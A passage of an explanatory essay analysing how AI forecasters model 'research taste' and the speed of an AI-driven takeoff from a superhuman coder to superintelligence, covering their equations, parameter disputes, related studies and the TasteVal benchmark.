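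Forethought's model assumes that once AI has automated AI research, AI software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Using an estimate by Greenblatt, Forethought also suggests that a millionfold increase in effective compute might put AI about three median-to-best gaps above the top human expert. If every gap multiplies taste by 3.25, the ceiling would be roughly 34 to 12,000 times the best human's taste, with a middle value of about 650, so a thousandfold advantage is well within the range.

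The comparison is weak support, though, because the range is largely guesswork. One commenter on Forethought's post asked why improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded. To make these estimates, he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. Lifland and Greenblatt gave feedback on Forethought's paper, so the two sets of guesses also aren't fully independent.

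### How much headroom the forecast needs

Kokotajlo and Lifland call their inference from the human distribution "highly speculative". They say they put little effort into estimating where the progress multiplier would level off, because the story would be basically the same if it leveled off at 1,000.

This is correct for the date of superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher with the taste of the best human already has a multiplier of 25, so taste would have to be 40 times the best human's to reach 1,000, and 80 times to reach the 2,000 that the forecast assumes. Under the formula for calendar time, a final multiplier of 1,000 instead of 2,000 makes the last gap only two to three weeks longer.

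The multiplier of 1,000,000 matters even less. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify it partly by arguing that AIs will make discoveries that human civilisation never could, which makes the multiplier infinite in some fields. But it would be infinite for such a discovery whether the AI needed a week or a century, so it can't be used to estimate how soon anything would happen.

A much lower ceiling on taste would slow the takeoff. If taste could reach only about ten times the best human's, the multiplier would stop at 250, and the last gap, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, would take 0.38 years instead of 0.16. If taste could reach only twice the best human's, no AI would have the taste the forecast expects of a superintelligent AI researcher, and the multiplier would stop at about 50. The 114 years of human-only research that the forecast puts between the superhuman AI researcher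 and superintelligence would then take more than two calendar years, if AI could get there at all.

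## How an AI would acquire research taste, and how long it would take

Taste far above the human level speeds up research only if someone can train an AI to have it. For the gap between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for what the coder still lacks:

| What the coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) | Calendar time |
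|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Training environments that cost no more compute than the coder's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 2.4 months |
| Training environments that cost much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |

A training environment is a set of scored tasks on which an AI practises by trial and error. The last column gives calendar time, calculated with the earlier formula as the progress multiplier rises from 5 to 25.

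The first possibility rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. If nobody can predict which skill AI will master last, that skill might be coding. Practice at coding might also make AI better at research.

In the second case, engineers know how to train the missing skills and just have to build and test the environments. The third case is similar, but the practice takes a lot of compute. A coder might have practised on medium-sized projects lasting months of its own working time, while a researcher would have to lead teams of agents through large projects lasting years. Human-only times assume a fixed supply of chips, so the company has to wait until better algorithms let it run the training on the chips it has.

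In the fourth case, more practice doesn't help. Research may require learning from very little data, which could depend on the AI's architecture and learning algorithm. Or the training method may work only where there are correct answers to check against. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such an obstacle to take years to overcome, but not decades. Their example is game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to go from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero. The interval was shorter, since AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and EfficientZero appeared in 2021. But the example makes the obstacle look easier to overcome than it would be under the human-only estimate, which holds compute fixed, because researchers had more compute every year.

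Mixing the last three cases in proportion to their probabilities gives a median of 4 years, the figure in the forecast. The mixture's 90th percentile is nearly 13 years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the mixture with a simpler distribution whose 90th percentile is 10 years.

They also argue that most obstacles that would rule out a SAR in 2027 would also rule out an SC, which the forecast assumes has already arrived. This argument works for shared obstacles, such as an inability to carry out long plans, but less well for the difficulty of scoring research, which coders mostly don't face.

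### Scoring a research choice

A test suite can show within minutes whether a program works. To score a choice of experiment, a company would have to know how much the experiment contributed compared with whatever else it could have run on the same chips, and it normally never runs the alternative. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker". They suggest four kinds of training task:

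- replicate a published paper;
- improve on the best published result for some problem;
- predict the result of an experiment before it runs;
- predict the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, using only knowledge from before then.

Replication has a known answer, but somebody else has already chosen the experiment, so it mostly trains implementation. Improving on a record does reward good choices, though each attempt requires a whole series of experiments. Predicting breakthroughs takes almost no compute, but history only contains the ideas people tried, so an AI that names a better one gets no credit.

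Predicting results looks the most practical, because a company runs thousands of experiments anyway and could ask the AI for a prediction each time. Predicting well would also help the AI choose experiments, because it could skip those with nearly certain results. If a researcher is 99% sure how a yes-or-no experiment will turn out, running it provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when the odds are even. The AI would still have to judge which uncertain results matter, since the result of a coin toss is also uncertain but teaches us nothing about AI.

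Kokotajlo and Lifland note that coding also includes tasks that are hard to score, such as writing clean, secure code that does what a scientist intended. The method that produced the superhuman coder (SC) might therefore produce a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) with a little adjustment. But scoring research would take much longer, because an expert can review a program in a day, while a research direction may take months to succeed or fail.

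### From superhuman to superintelligent researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a simple model of diminishing returns for the next gap, from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). They assume every doubling of the total research effort ever spent on AI algorithms improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. Since the SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, going from the SAR to the SIAR should take twice as many doublings as going from a median-ability AI to the SAR.

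The calculation has four steps:

1. When AI first matches the company's median researcher, the total stock of effort is about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate.
2. Human researchers need another 5 years to reach the SAR. The stock grows from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5 or about 0.58 doublings.
3. Twice as many doublings means a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, so the stock has to grow from 15 to 33.75.
4. The difference is 18.75 years, or about 19.

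In general,

T = (S + x) × [((S + x) ÷ S)² − 1],

where T is the human-only time from SAR to SIAR, S is the stock when AI matches the median researcher, and x is the number of years from there to the SAR. If x is 10 instead of 5, the stock doubles from 10 to 20 and then has to quadruple to 80, which takes 60 years.

The forecast for this gap therefore depends heavily on x. Kokotajlo and Lifland give x an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, and putting those two values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years. That nearly matches the forecast's interval of 2.3 to 380 years, so nearly all the uncertainty about this gap comes from uncertainty about the previous one. Their simulation also correlates the two gaps directly, at 0.8, so a long first gap usually means a very long second one.

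The central value of 5 years for x comes from the 4 years between SC and SAR, plus a little for the time between the median-level AI and the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the second interval at up to three calendar months and convert it to up to three human-only years. But with the SC's multiplier of 5, three calendar months equal only 15 months of human work. Correcting this lowers x to about 4.6 and the 19 years to about 16.5, a small change for this forecast.

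The 95 years between the SIAR and artificial superintelligence come from the same reasoning. That gap counts as 1.5 jumps the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. If each jump multiplies the stock by 2.25, the stock grows from about 34 years to 114, which takes 80 years. The simulation's median is somewhat higher because the simulation varies the inputs. The forecast's upper end of a million years also comes from this reasoning. If x is 25, each jump multiplies the stock by 12.25, and three jumps beyond the SIAR would take nearly 800,000 years.

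### The dispute over returns to research

The model's parameter r is the number of times the AI's research ability doubles when total research effort doubles once. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the SAR makes research about five times as fast as a median-level AI does, which is 2.3 doublings. If those doublings take 0.58 doublings of effort, r is about 4. If they take a full doubling of effort, as they do when x is 10, r is about 2.3.

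They attribute the factor of five to their survey of eight researchers, but neither of the survey's medians was 5. If they used the 3.25 for taste here, as they do for the SIAR's multiplier, r would be 2.9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Once AI does all the research, r determines whether progress speeds up. Suppose research goes twice as fast whenever the AI becomes twice as able. Each doubling of ability then takes

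2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At an r of 4, each doubling takes 59% as long as the last, and at an r of 2 it takes 71% as long. At 1.2 the figure is 89%, so progress accelerates only slightly. Below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last.

Tom Davidson, the lead developer of the model that Kokotajlo and Lifland borrowed from, had a best guess of 2 for r in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Starting from a stock of 15 years, two fivefold improvements would take about 19 years of human-only research at an r of 4, 60 years at 2, and 200 years at 1.2. With the forecast's multipliers, these become less than four calendar months, eleven months, and more than three years, respectively.

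Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson mainly over how to measure improvements in algorithms. Davidson mostly measured efficiency, meaning how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match the performance of a 2015 one. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measuring "down", and would also measure "up" by asking how much more compute the 2015 algorithm would need to match the 2025 one.

The two measurements can give very different results. Suppose an old algorithm scores 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and a new one scores 20. With 10,000 units of compute, the old one scores 40 and the new one 80. The new algorithm needs only 100 units to score 40, so measured down it is 100 times as efficient. The old one would need 100 million units to score 80, so measured up the new one is 10,000 times as efficient, which is twice as many doublings.

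Davidson doubles r to allow for this, which would be exactly right in the example. But if the old algorithm levelled off at 60 points, no amount of compute would get it to 80, and the gain measured by the compute it would need to get there would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI research produces enough gains of this kind that doubling r is too small a correction.

They have a good case that efficiency measurements miss something, but it doesn't follow that r is 4, because an infinite gain in one comparison doesn't show how much faster the new AI will do research. Their figure is also based on guesses about the stock of effort, the time to the SAR and the value of the best researchers, while Davidson's starts from observed improvements in algorithms.

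The need for experiments is a reason to expect a lower r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model assumes thinking alone drives progress. If experiments matter too, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need, the model overstates how likely progress is to accelerate. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued on similar grounds that r is near or below 1, or soon would be, and that software on fixed chips would improve less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments lower r but expect it to stay well above 1. Their survey answers already allow for limited compute, so their estimate includes part of this effect.

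### FutureSearch's slower forecasts

The FutureSearch forecasters also gave experiments as a reason for slower progress. If the SC arrives in March 2027, their combined median for the SAR is October 2027, three months later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain that real experiments can take weeks or months and that researchers need to know a great deal about their organisation and colleagues. They also doubt that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use instead of serving paying customers.

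Slow experiments would explain why FutureSearch expects a longer calendar gap between SAR and SIAR than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, even though its estimate of the human-only time is shorter. If every experiment takes three weeks and depends on the result of the one before, a company can run only 17 in a row each year, however good its researchers are.

However, FutureSearch's forecasters give less weight to very long delays. The upper end of their human-only range is 27 years, compared with 380 in the takeoff forecast. They disagree with that forecast most about when the takeoff starts. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder as 2033.

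### Learning from experiments

People acquire research taste mostly by running experiments in their own field, whereas these forecasts treat it as something a company can train into an AI before putting it to work. A newcomer can't make up for missing observations by thinking harder, and for a really new method nobody has those observations.

Taste also goes out of date, since a hunch that was reliable for last year's models may be wrong for this year's. This would happen faster at an automated company, because at a progress multiplier of 25 the company would go through five years of algorithmic change in about ten weeks.

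An AI could compensate by seeing more experiments than a person does, learning more from each one, or thinking for longer about each choice. Seeing more is the most obvious advantage. If 1,700 researchers each follow 50 experiments a year, an AI that learns from all their records sees 85,000, including the failures that never appear in papers. These records would give the AI a start, though they leave out a lot, such as why somebody distrusted a result. General habits from coding, such as isolating one cause at a time, would probably transfer too, and a superhuman coder could run huge numbers of small experiments quickly. But the most expensive decisions are about large training runs, which are few, and small experiments may be a poor guide to them.

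*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested how far extra thought and quick experiments can improve an AI's choices. The agent in the study writes and improves machine-learning programs, with one GPU and 24 hours for each of 20 tasks. At each step it drafts 15 candidate programs but runs only one, normally chosen at random. In one modified version, a language model compares the candidates using earlier programs and their scores. In a second, the model also spends five minutes on small pilot experiments for most choices.

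The agent's average score was 0.684 with random choice, 0.711 with reasoning and 0.729 with pilots, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. With either reasoning or pilots, the agent needed only about 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24. Since the hardware was the same, the agent had roughly 1.6 times the taste of one that picks among its own ideas at random. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because a run with either method had a 59% chance of beating a run without it, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

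Always picking the candidate with the best true score would have raised the average to 0.759, so the pilots achieved about 60% of the gain possible from selection alone. A higher average would have required better candidates or a search that planned further ahead.

Foster and colleagues didn't train these models to have taste. They used an ordinary language model with its weights frozen, so the gains come from using existing taste more carefully and from collecting new evidence. A separate test shows how much each contributes. Given 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, models had to pick the one that eventually led to the better program:

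| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One leading model, reasoning only | 65% to 67% |
| Three leading models, with one weighing all their arguments | 69% |
| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of experiments helped far more than combining the reasoning of three models, which supports the view that reasoning is a poor substitute for running experiments. The result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to automate research, because such short experiments were enough to improve most of the choices. However, pilots on the full dataset were more reliable than pilots on a sample, so shrinking an experiment does lose information.

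### Training on what other researchers valued

Two other groups trained models to have a kind of taste, and avoided the scoring problem by using the reactions of human researchers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and period, and rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper in each pair based on the titles and abstracts.

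Their best model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. In this test, a model sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so guessing would score only 25%. Their best model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, which suggests that some of this judgement transfers between fields.

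Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. For each paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared them in pairs, and ideas that won more often earned a higher reward. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. But using an untrained judge still gave a win rate of 73%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to test whether the ideas were good.

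Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' publication decisions in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches that contained the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. The models learned to predict which of four journal tiers each article had appeared in, where guessing would score 25%.

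In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, and eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. But the best model was trained on 4,479 labelled examples, while the editors had no such practice, and only about three editors voted on each pitch. The result is good evidence that journals' decisions follow a pattern a model can learn, but weaker evidence that the model is better than editors at judging research.

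One of their comparisons is relevant to whether the methods behind the superhuman coder will also work for research. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, which has worked very well for code and mathematics, reached only 40.3%. Showing the model examples with the right answers worked much better. This was one setup in one field, but it suggests that training taste may take more than small adjustments to those methods.

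Gong and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's taste becomes outdated. A model trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from the second half of 2025 onwards, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent examples. The older model's advantage over guessing was about a third smaller, although a smaller training set may explain part of the difference. It rated too many pitches as exceptional because journals had become more selective. AI research changes much faster than management research, so a model's taste in AI research probably becomes outdated faster. Retraining took at most about eight GPU-hours for each field, so an update takes very little compute once the new examples exist.

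Both studies train taste in topics and ideas, as judged by other researchers, but the takeoff forecast depends on taste in experiments, measured by progress per unit of compute. A paper can get thousands of citations even if its method wastes compute. Abstracts also usually reveal how the experiments turned out, which a researcher can't know when choosing which ones to run. A model that learns from a whole community also tends to pick up its typical preferences, while a SAR has to match the best researcher. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026) target the taste of individual researchers instead.

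The 1,000 pairs that Foster and colleagues used for testing are closer to what a company would need for training. Each candidate's score is the best result the agent eventually reached by building on it, so an idea that starts poorly can still win if it leads to good results later. The scores are somewhat biased because the agent worked more on candidates that did well early, but research agents produce this kind of data automatically whenever they work.

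For small experiments, then, the missing training environments might not cost much more than the coder's. Large experiments take far more compute per choice. The main evaluation by Foster and colleagues used 200 GPUs for a day, or 4,800 GPU-hours, and included thousands of small choices. One training run on 1,000 GPUs for three weeks uses about 100 times as much compute and shows the result of a single choice. If taste in small experiments doesn't carry over to large ones, the company is in the third of Kokotajlo and Lifland's four cases, where human researchers would need about five years.

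## Research taste in the revised AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the takeoff forecast in December 2025, an AI's research taste rises continuously with effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). The milestones are points along this rise, whereas in the earlier forecast taste rose in steps from one milestone to the next.

In April, the AI Futures Project used one model for the time until a superhuman coder and another for everything after. It later found faults in the first model, which implied that if AI doubled the speed of research and then never improved again, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. The model also left out experiment compute, and a bug made it overstate how much early AI systems speed up research. Correcting these faults and updating some estimates made the forecast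 date for full coding automation three to five years later.

The takeoff forecast accounted for ideas getting harder to find only through the parameter r, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had inferred from a guess about human-only time. The new model uses the same equations from the present to superintelligence and lets compute grow throughout, so it gives less weight to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

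### The equations

Human taste comes first. The model assumes that it is lognormal, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and Lifland put a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, at 3.7. Someone z standard deviations above the median therefore has a taste of

3.7^(z/3.1) ≈ 1.53^z.

This gives about 0.75 at the 25th percentile and 1.7 at the 90th.

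The model measures AI taste on the same scale, and every tenfold increase in effective compute raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations. This relationship depends on two estimates, how much taste an automated coder has and the rate at which taste rises with effective compute. The forecasters based the rate on how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures.

Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, AI taste is a power of effective compute, E:

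AI taste ∝ E^m.

Here m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. In Lifland's median case in December 2025, m was 0.248, so taste doubled for every 16-fold increase in effective compute. At that rate, an AI needs about 195 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to that of the 99.9th percentile. Going from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far and takes about 38,000 times as much. The 195-fold increase is almost the same as the 200-fold gap behind Davidson's calculations.

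Next comes the taste of the whole company, T. AIs replace every researcher whose taste is worse than theirs, and T is the average over the AIs and the people who remain. If the AIs take over the decisions of the people they replace, T changes like this:

| AI's taste, as a percentile of the company's researchers | Company's taste, compared with having no AI |
|---|---|
| 25th | 1.04 times |
| 50th | 1.12 times |
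| 90th | 1.6 times |
| 99.9th | 3.4 times |

An AI with the median researcher's taste therefore improves the company's choice of experiments only slightly. Most of the gain comes as the AI surpasses the best human researchers in taste.

Experiment throughput, X, depends on coding labour and experiment compute. The model combines them with the same kind of formula that economists use for labour and compute, with a ρ of −0.155. Because both inputs have diminishing returns, ten times as much parallel coding labour counts as only about three times as much, and ten times the experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The forecasters are very unsure how large a speed-up a company could get from unlimited coding labour alone, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.

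Research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, T × X. Software efficiency, S, then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X,

where dS/dt is the rate at which S increases. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = S^(−β) × T × X.

The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case it is 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 20% unless research effort rises to compensate. Better software also raises effective compute, which gives the next AI better taste and so helps it improve software further.

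### When taste alone speeds up progress

Suppose AI already makes all the research decisions, and the company's chips and experiment throughput stay constant. Effective compute then grows only through better software, so taste grows in proportion to S^m. Putting this into the last equation gives

growth rate ∝ S^(−β) × S^m = S^(m−β).

If m is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is less than β, taste improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress slows down.

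The table shows one example on each side of the threshold, along with a company whose taste never improves. In all three, β is 0.315 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months.

| | No improvement in taste (m = 0) | Lifland's median (m = 0.248) | Above the threshold (m = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate when S doubles | −20% | −5% | +24% |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 21 months | 4.6 months | 13 days |
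| Time for all ten doublings | 97 months | 37 months | 14 months |
| Increase in AI taste over that time | none | 5.6 times | 79 times |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The company in the middle column has no taste-only singularity, but improving taste still lets it reach ten doublings in three years instead of eight. Taste can therefore matter even when a company doesn't meet the threshold for progress to accelerate by itself.

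The AI Futures Project describes the acceleration by comparing successive doublings of AI's effect on research speed. When taste is the only thing improving, each doubling takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is the formula from the dispute over returns to research, with r equal to m/β. In the median case r is only 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In the takeoff forecast each took about 70% as long as the last. To match that with a β of 0.315, m would have to be about 0.65, which is 2.6 times Lifland's median.

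Most of the difference comes from how fast AIs gain taste. The forecasters had already estimated in April the ratio between the best and the median researcher, and they consider their new β fairly favourable to fast progress. But the takeoff forecast had no separate estimate of how taste rises with effective compute. The forecasters later made one from historical data, and it was much lower than their old numbers had implied. The data were about other skills, but taste could improve faster or slower than those did.

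### How likely a taste-only singularity is

Lifland was uncertain enough about these parameters that 38% of the December 2025 simulations had a taste-only singularity. In 17%, the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the takeoff forecast. That share was 35% among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. The forecasters had assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding probably improve quickly at taste too. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that an early start should go with a fast takeoff, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have many more chips by the time it happens.

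A takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because compute keeps growing. If a company quadrupled its training compute every year, an m of 0.248 would raise its AI's taste by 41% a year even if its software did not improve. The extra chips would also let it run more experiments. Even so, the median simulation with Lifland's parameters took five years to go from an automated coder to superintelligence, compared with about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence in the takeoff forecast.

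The model gave a 43% chance that this period would last less than three years. Lifland raised that to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the chance of less than one year only from 26% to 30%. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment and said he trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for the date of the automated coder.

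Jaffe and Sherburn report that 51% of simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 have a taste-only singularity, and that a slope based on their TasteVal results would raise this to 88%. The 38% and the 51% come from different forecasters, so they don't show that anyone became more confident over those eight months.

The forecasters disagree most about the slope of taste, the rate at which AIs climb the human scale. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 medians are 2.3 for Lifland, up from 2.1, about 2.7 for Halstead and 3 for Kokotajlo. These seem to be standard deviations per year of progress at the present pace. If so, Kokotajlo's slope would double an AI's taste about every 7.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability on which the best models currently gain about 15 points a year. Jaffe and Sherburn give about 8 points for his parameters.

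The next table converts the slopes into values of m. It assumes that Lifland's slope was already 2.1 in December 2025 and keeps β and the growth of effective compute at their values in that median case.

| Forecaster | Slope | Taste at the 99.9th percentile | m | Effective compute needed to go from median to 99.9th percentile | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
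| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 195 times | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 120 times | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 60 times | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 40 times | 0.90 |

All four rows are fairly close to the threshold, where the last column would be exactly 1. Progress slows down slightly with a slope of 2.3 and speeds up with a slope of 2.7, and nobody can estimate the slope precisely enough to rule out either. This is why a modest change in the slope can change the share of simulations with a singularity so much, and why the 38% and the 51% are less different than they look.

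The time from automated coder to superintelligence is also very sensitive to the slope. Several other uncertain parameters can lengthen it to more than six and a half years, including the automated coder's initial taste, the gap between the median and the best researcher, and how much research slows when experiment compute is cut to a tenth.

The August 2026 version also made very fast takeoffs less likely by requiring the company to train a new model before it can use a better algorithm. In the December version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. If training takes three months, the AI that chooses this month's experiments has the taste that the company's software could produce three months ago. The condition m > β doesn't account for this delay, so a simulation can meet it and still have a slower takeoff than the equations above suggest. By November 2026, though, Lifland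 and colleagues believed AI was already speeding up progress more than they had thought likely in their August forecasts.

A simpler model would need fewer uncertain parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that complicated models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand. Its own model, which METR sees as a model of timelines, doesn't treat taste and software engineering as separate skills, so it doesn't require guessing a slope for taste. But it also can't represent the period when a company has automated its coding and still relies on people to choose its experiments, which is when the AI Futures Model's taste equations start to matter most.

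### Kwa's objections

In the model, the best 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1% of a company's taste. Kwa thought this was too little for the people who set everyone else's direction. Lifland replied that the team had meant to replace the average with something else but hadn't done so in time.

A different rule could change the forecast considerably. If the best 0.3% had half the influence over which experiments a company runs, the company's taste would be about 2.4 before AI made any difference, instead of 1.1. Replacing everyone with AIs at the 99.9th percentile would then multiply its taste by only 1.6, instead of 3.4. That is close to the 1.8 that the takeoff forecast's square-root rule gives for taste, so the old forecast may have been more realistic on this point. Kwa's objection matters mostly before the superhuman AI researcher arrives. Once AIs make all the decisions, the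 company's taste is the AIs' taste under any rule, and the condition for a taste-only singularity stays the same.

Kwa also questioned the formula for experiment throughput. The forecasters estimated its parameters by asking how human researchers would cope with much more or less compute, or with unlimited coding labour. A superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate a large workforce better than people can. Lifland agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AIs and humans working in parallel. Kwa wasn't sure whether this would differ from giving the AIs better taste. The two partly overlap under the takeoff forecast's definition, which counts getting an equally useful result from less compute as taste.

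The most consequential objection concerns AIs far above the human range. The model assumes that each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by about 1.5, no matter how far the AI is above the median. An AI nine standard deviations up would then have about

3.7^(9/3) ≈ 50

times the median researcher's taste. Kwa had no idea whether such an AI could really find research ideas 50 times as good. Nine standard deviations is roughly where the model places a superintelligent AI researcher, so this is a central case for the forecast. But only about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that far above the median, and roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived. No survey of humans can check the number.

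Lifland offered some evidence that the assumption works within the human range. In a survey of twelve people, he compared the value of a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with its value between the median and the top. If taste is lognormal, the ratio of the two should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 for an assumed population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100. Lifland told readers to take this with "a huge grain of salt".

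The survey is a weak test even of the human range, because more than half of the distance from the median to the top lies above the 90th percentile. In a population of 1,000, if a standard deviation above the 90th percentile were worth only half as much on a logarithmic scale as one below it, the ratio would fall only to about 0.7. Twelve people guessing about their colleagues could easily miss a difference of that size.

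There is no evidence of this kind above the human range, where the singularity condition applies. The calculation assumes that AI has already automated all of AI research, so its taste is at least as good as the best human's. The forecasters' estimate of m relies on how fast AIs pass through the human range and how much taste varies among people. If a standard deviation were worth half as much beyond the best human, Lifland's December m would fall to 0.124, and each doubling of taste would take nearly three times as long as the last. Kokotajlo's m would also drop well below β. A standard deviation could equally be worth more there, which would make a taste-only singularity more likely than the forecasters think. The 38% and 51% reflect Lifland's and Kokotajlo's uncertainty about the model's parameters, but leave out most of the uncertainty about whether a standard deviation is worth the same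 above the human range.

### The ceiling on taste

Lifland also pointed out that the model puts a ceiling on taste rather than extending the exponential indefinitely, so AI taste grows more slowly as it approaches the limit. The exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. The AI Futures Project left the ceiling out when it calculated how often a taste-only singularity occurs. It found that the ceiling slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on when superintelligence arrives.

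That depends on the ceiling being high. Any ceiling ends a taste-only singularity, because m shrinks as taste levels off and eventually drops below β. If taste levels off along a logistic curve, for example, a company that starts with an m of 0.63 and a β of 0.315 stops accelerating when its AI reaches half the maximum taste. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the best human's taste, the headroom Kokotajlo and Lifland suggested in April, acceleration stops at 500 times, well above the 80 times that the takeoff forecast assigns to superintelligence. With a ceiling of 20 times, it stops at 10 times, before the company has built a superintelligent AI researcher.

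## Tests of research taste in AI models

The AI Futures Project estimated the slope of AI taste from how quickly AIs had improved at other skills. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, published the most direct measurement so far, using their benchmark TasteVal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the benchmark's design, so it isn't a fully independent check on their forecasts.

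### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model, fine-tuning an existing model, and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that no solutions end up online, but they published one that they didn't use. In it, a researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts new text, with each language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language the same share would mean repeating the Zulu text nearly five times. The researcher has to decide whether that is worthwhile, how to filter out spam, and which of these questions are worth testing with an experiment.

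The model under test, called the Researcher, makes these decisions but writes no code. It describes each experiment to a second AI, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Coder runs the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder doesn't fill the gap, and the Researcher has to try again. This split doesn't seem to lower models' scores, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same doing both jobs itself as it did working through a separate Coder.

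Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher can see its score on one dataset, but its final result comes from another that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and with the same Coder. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

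The main measure is the compute multiplier, the expert's compute divided by the model's compute for reaching the same score. If the best expert reaches their final score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. The expert needed an estimated 7% of the budget, or just under three hours, to match the final score of OpenAI's o1, so o1 has a multiplier of 0.07.

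This comparison works poorly for models far from the expert's level. Every model that ends below the expert's first result would get the same multiplier, and if a model passes the expert early, its multiplier doesn't reflect how far ahead it finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Opus 5, then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

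### How the models did

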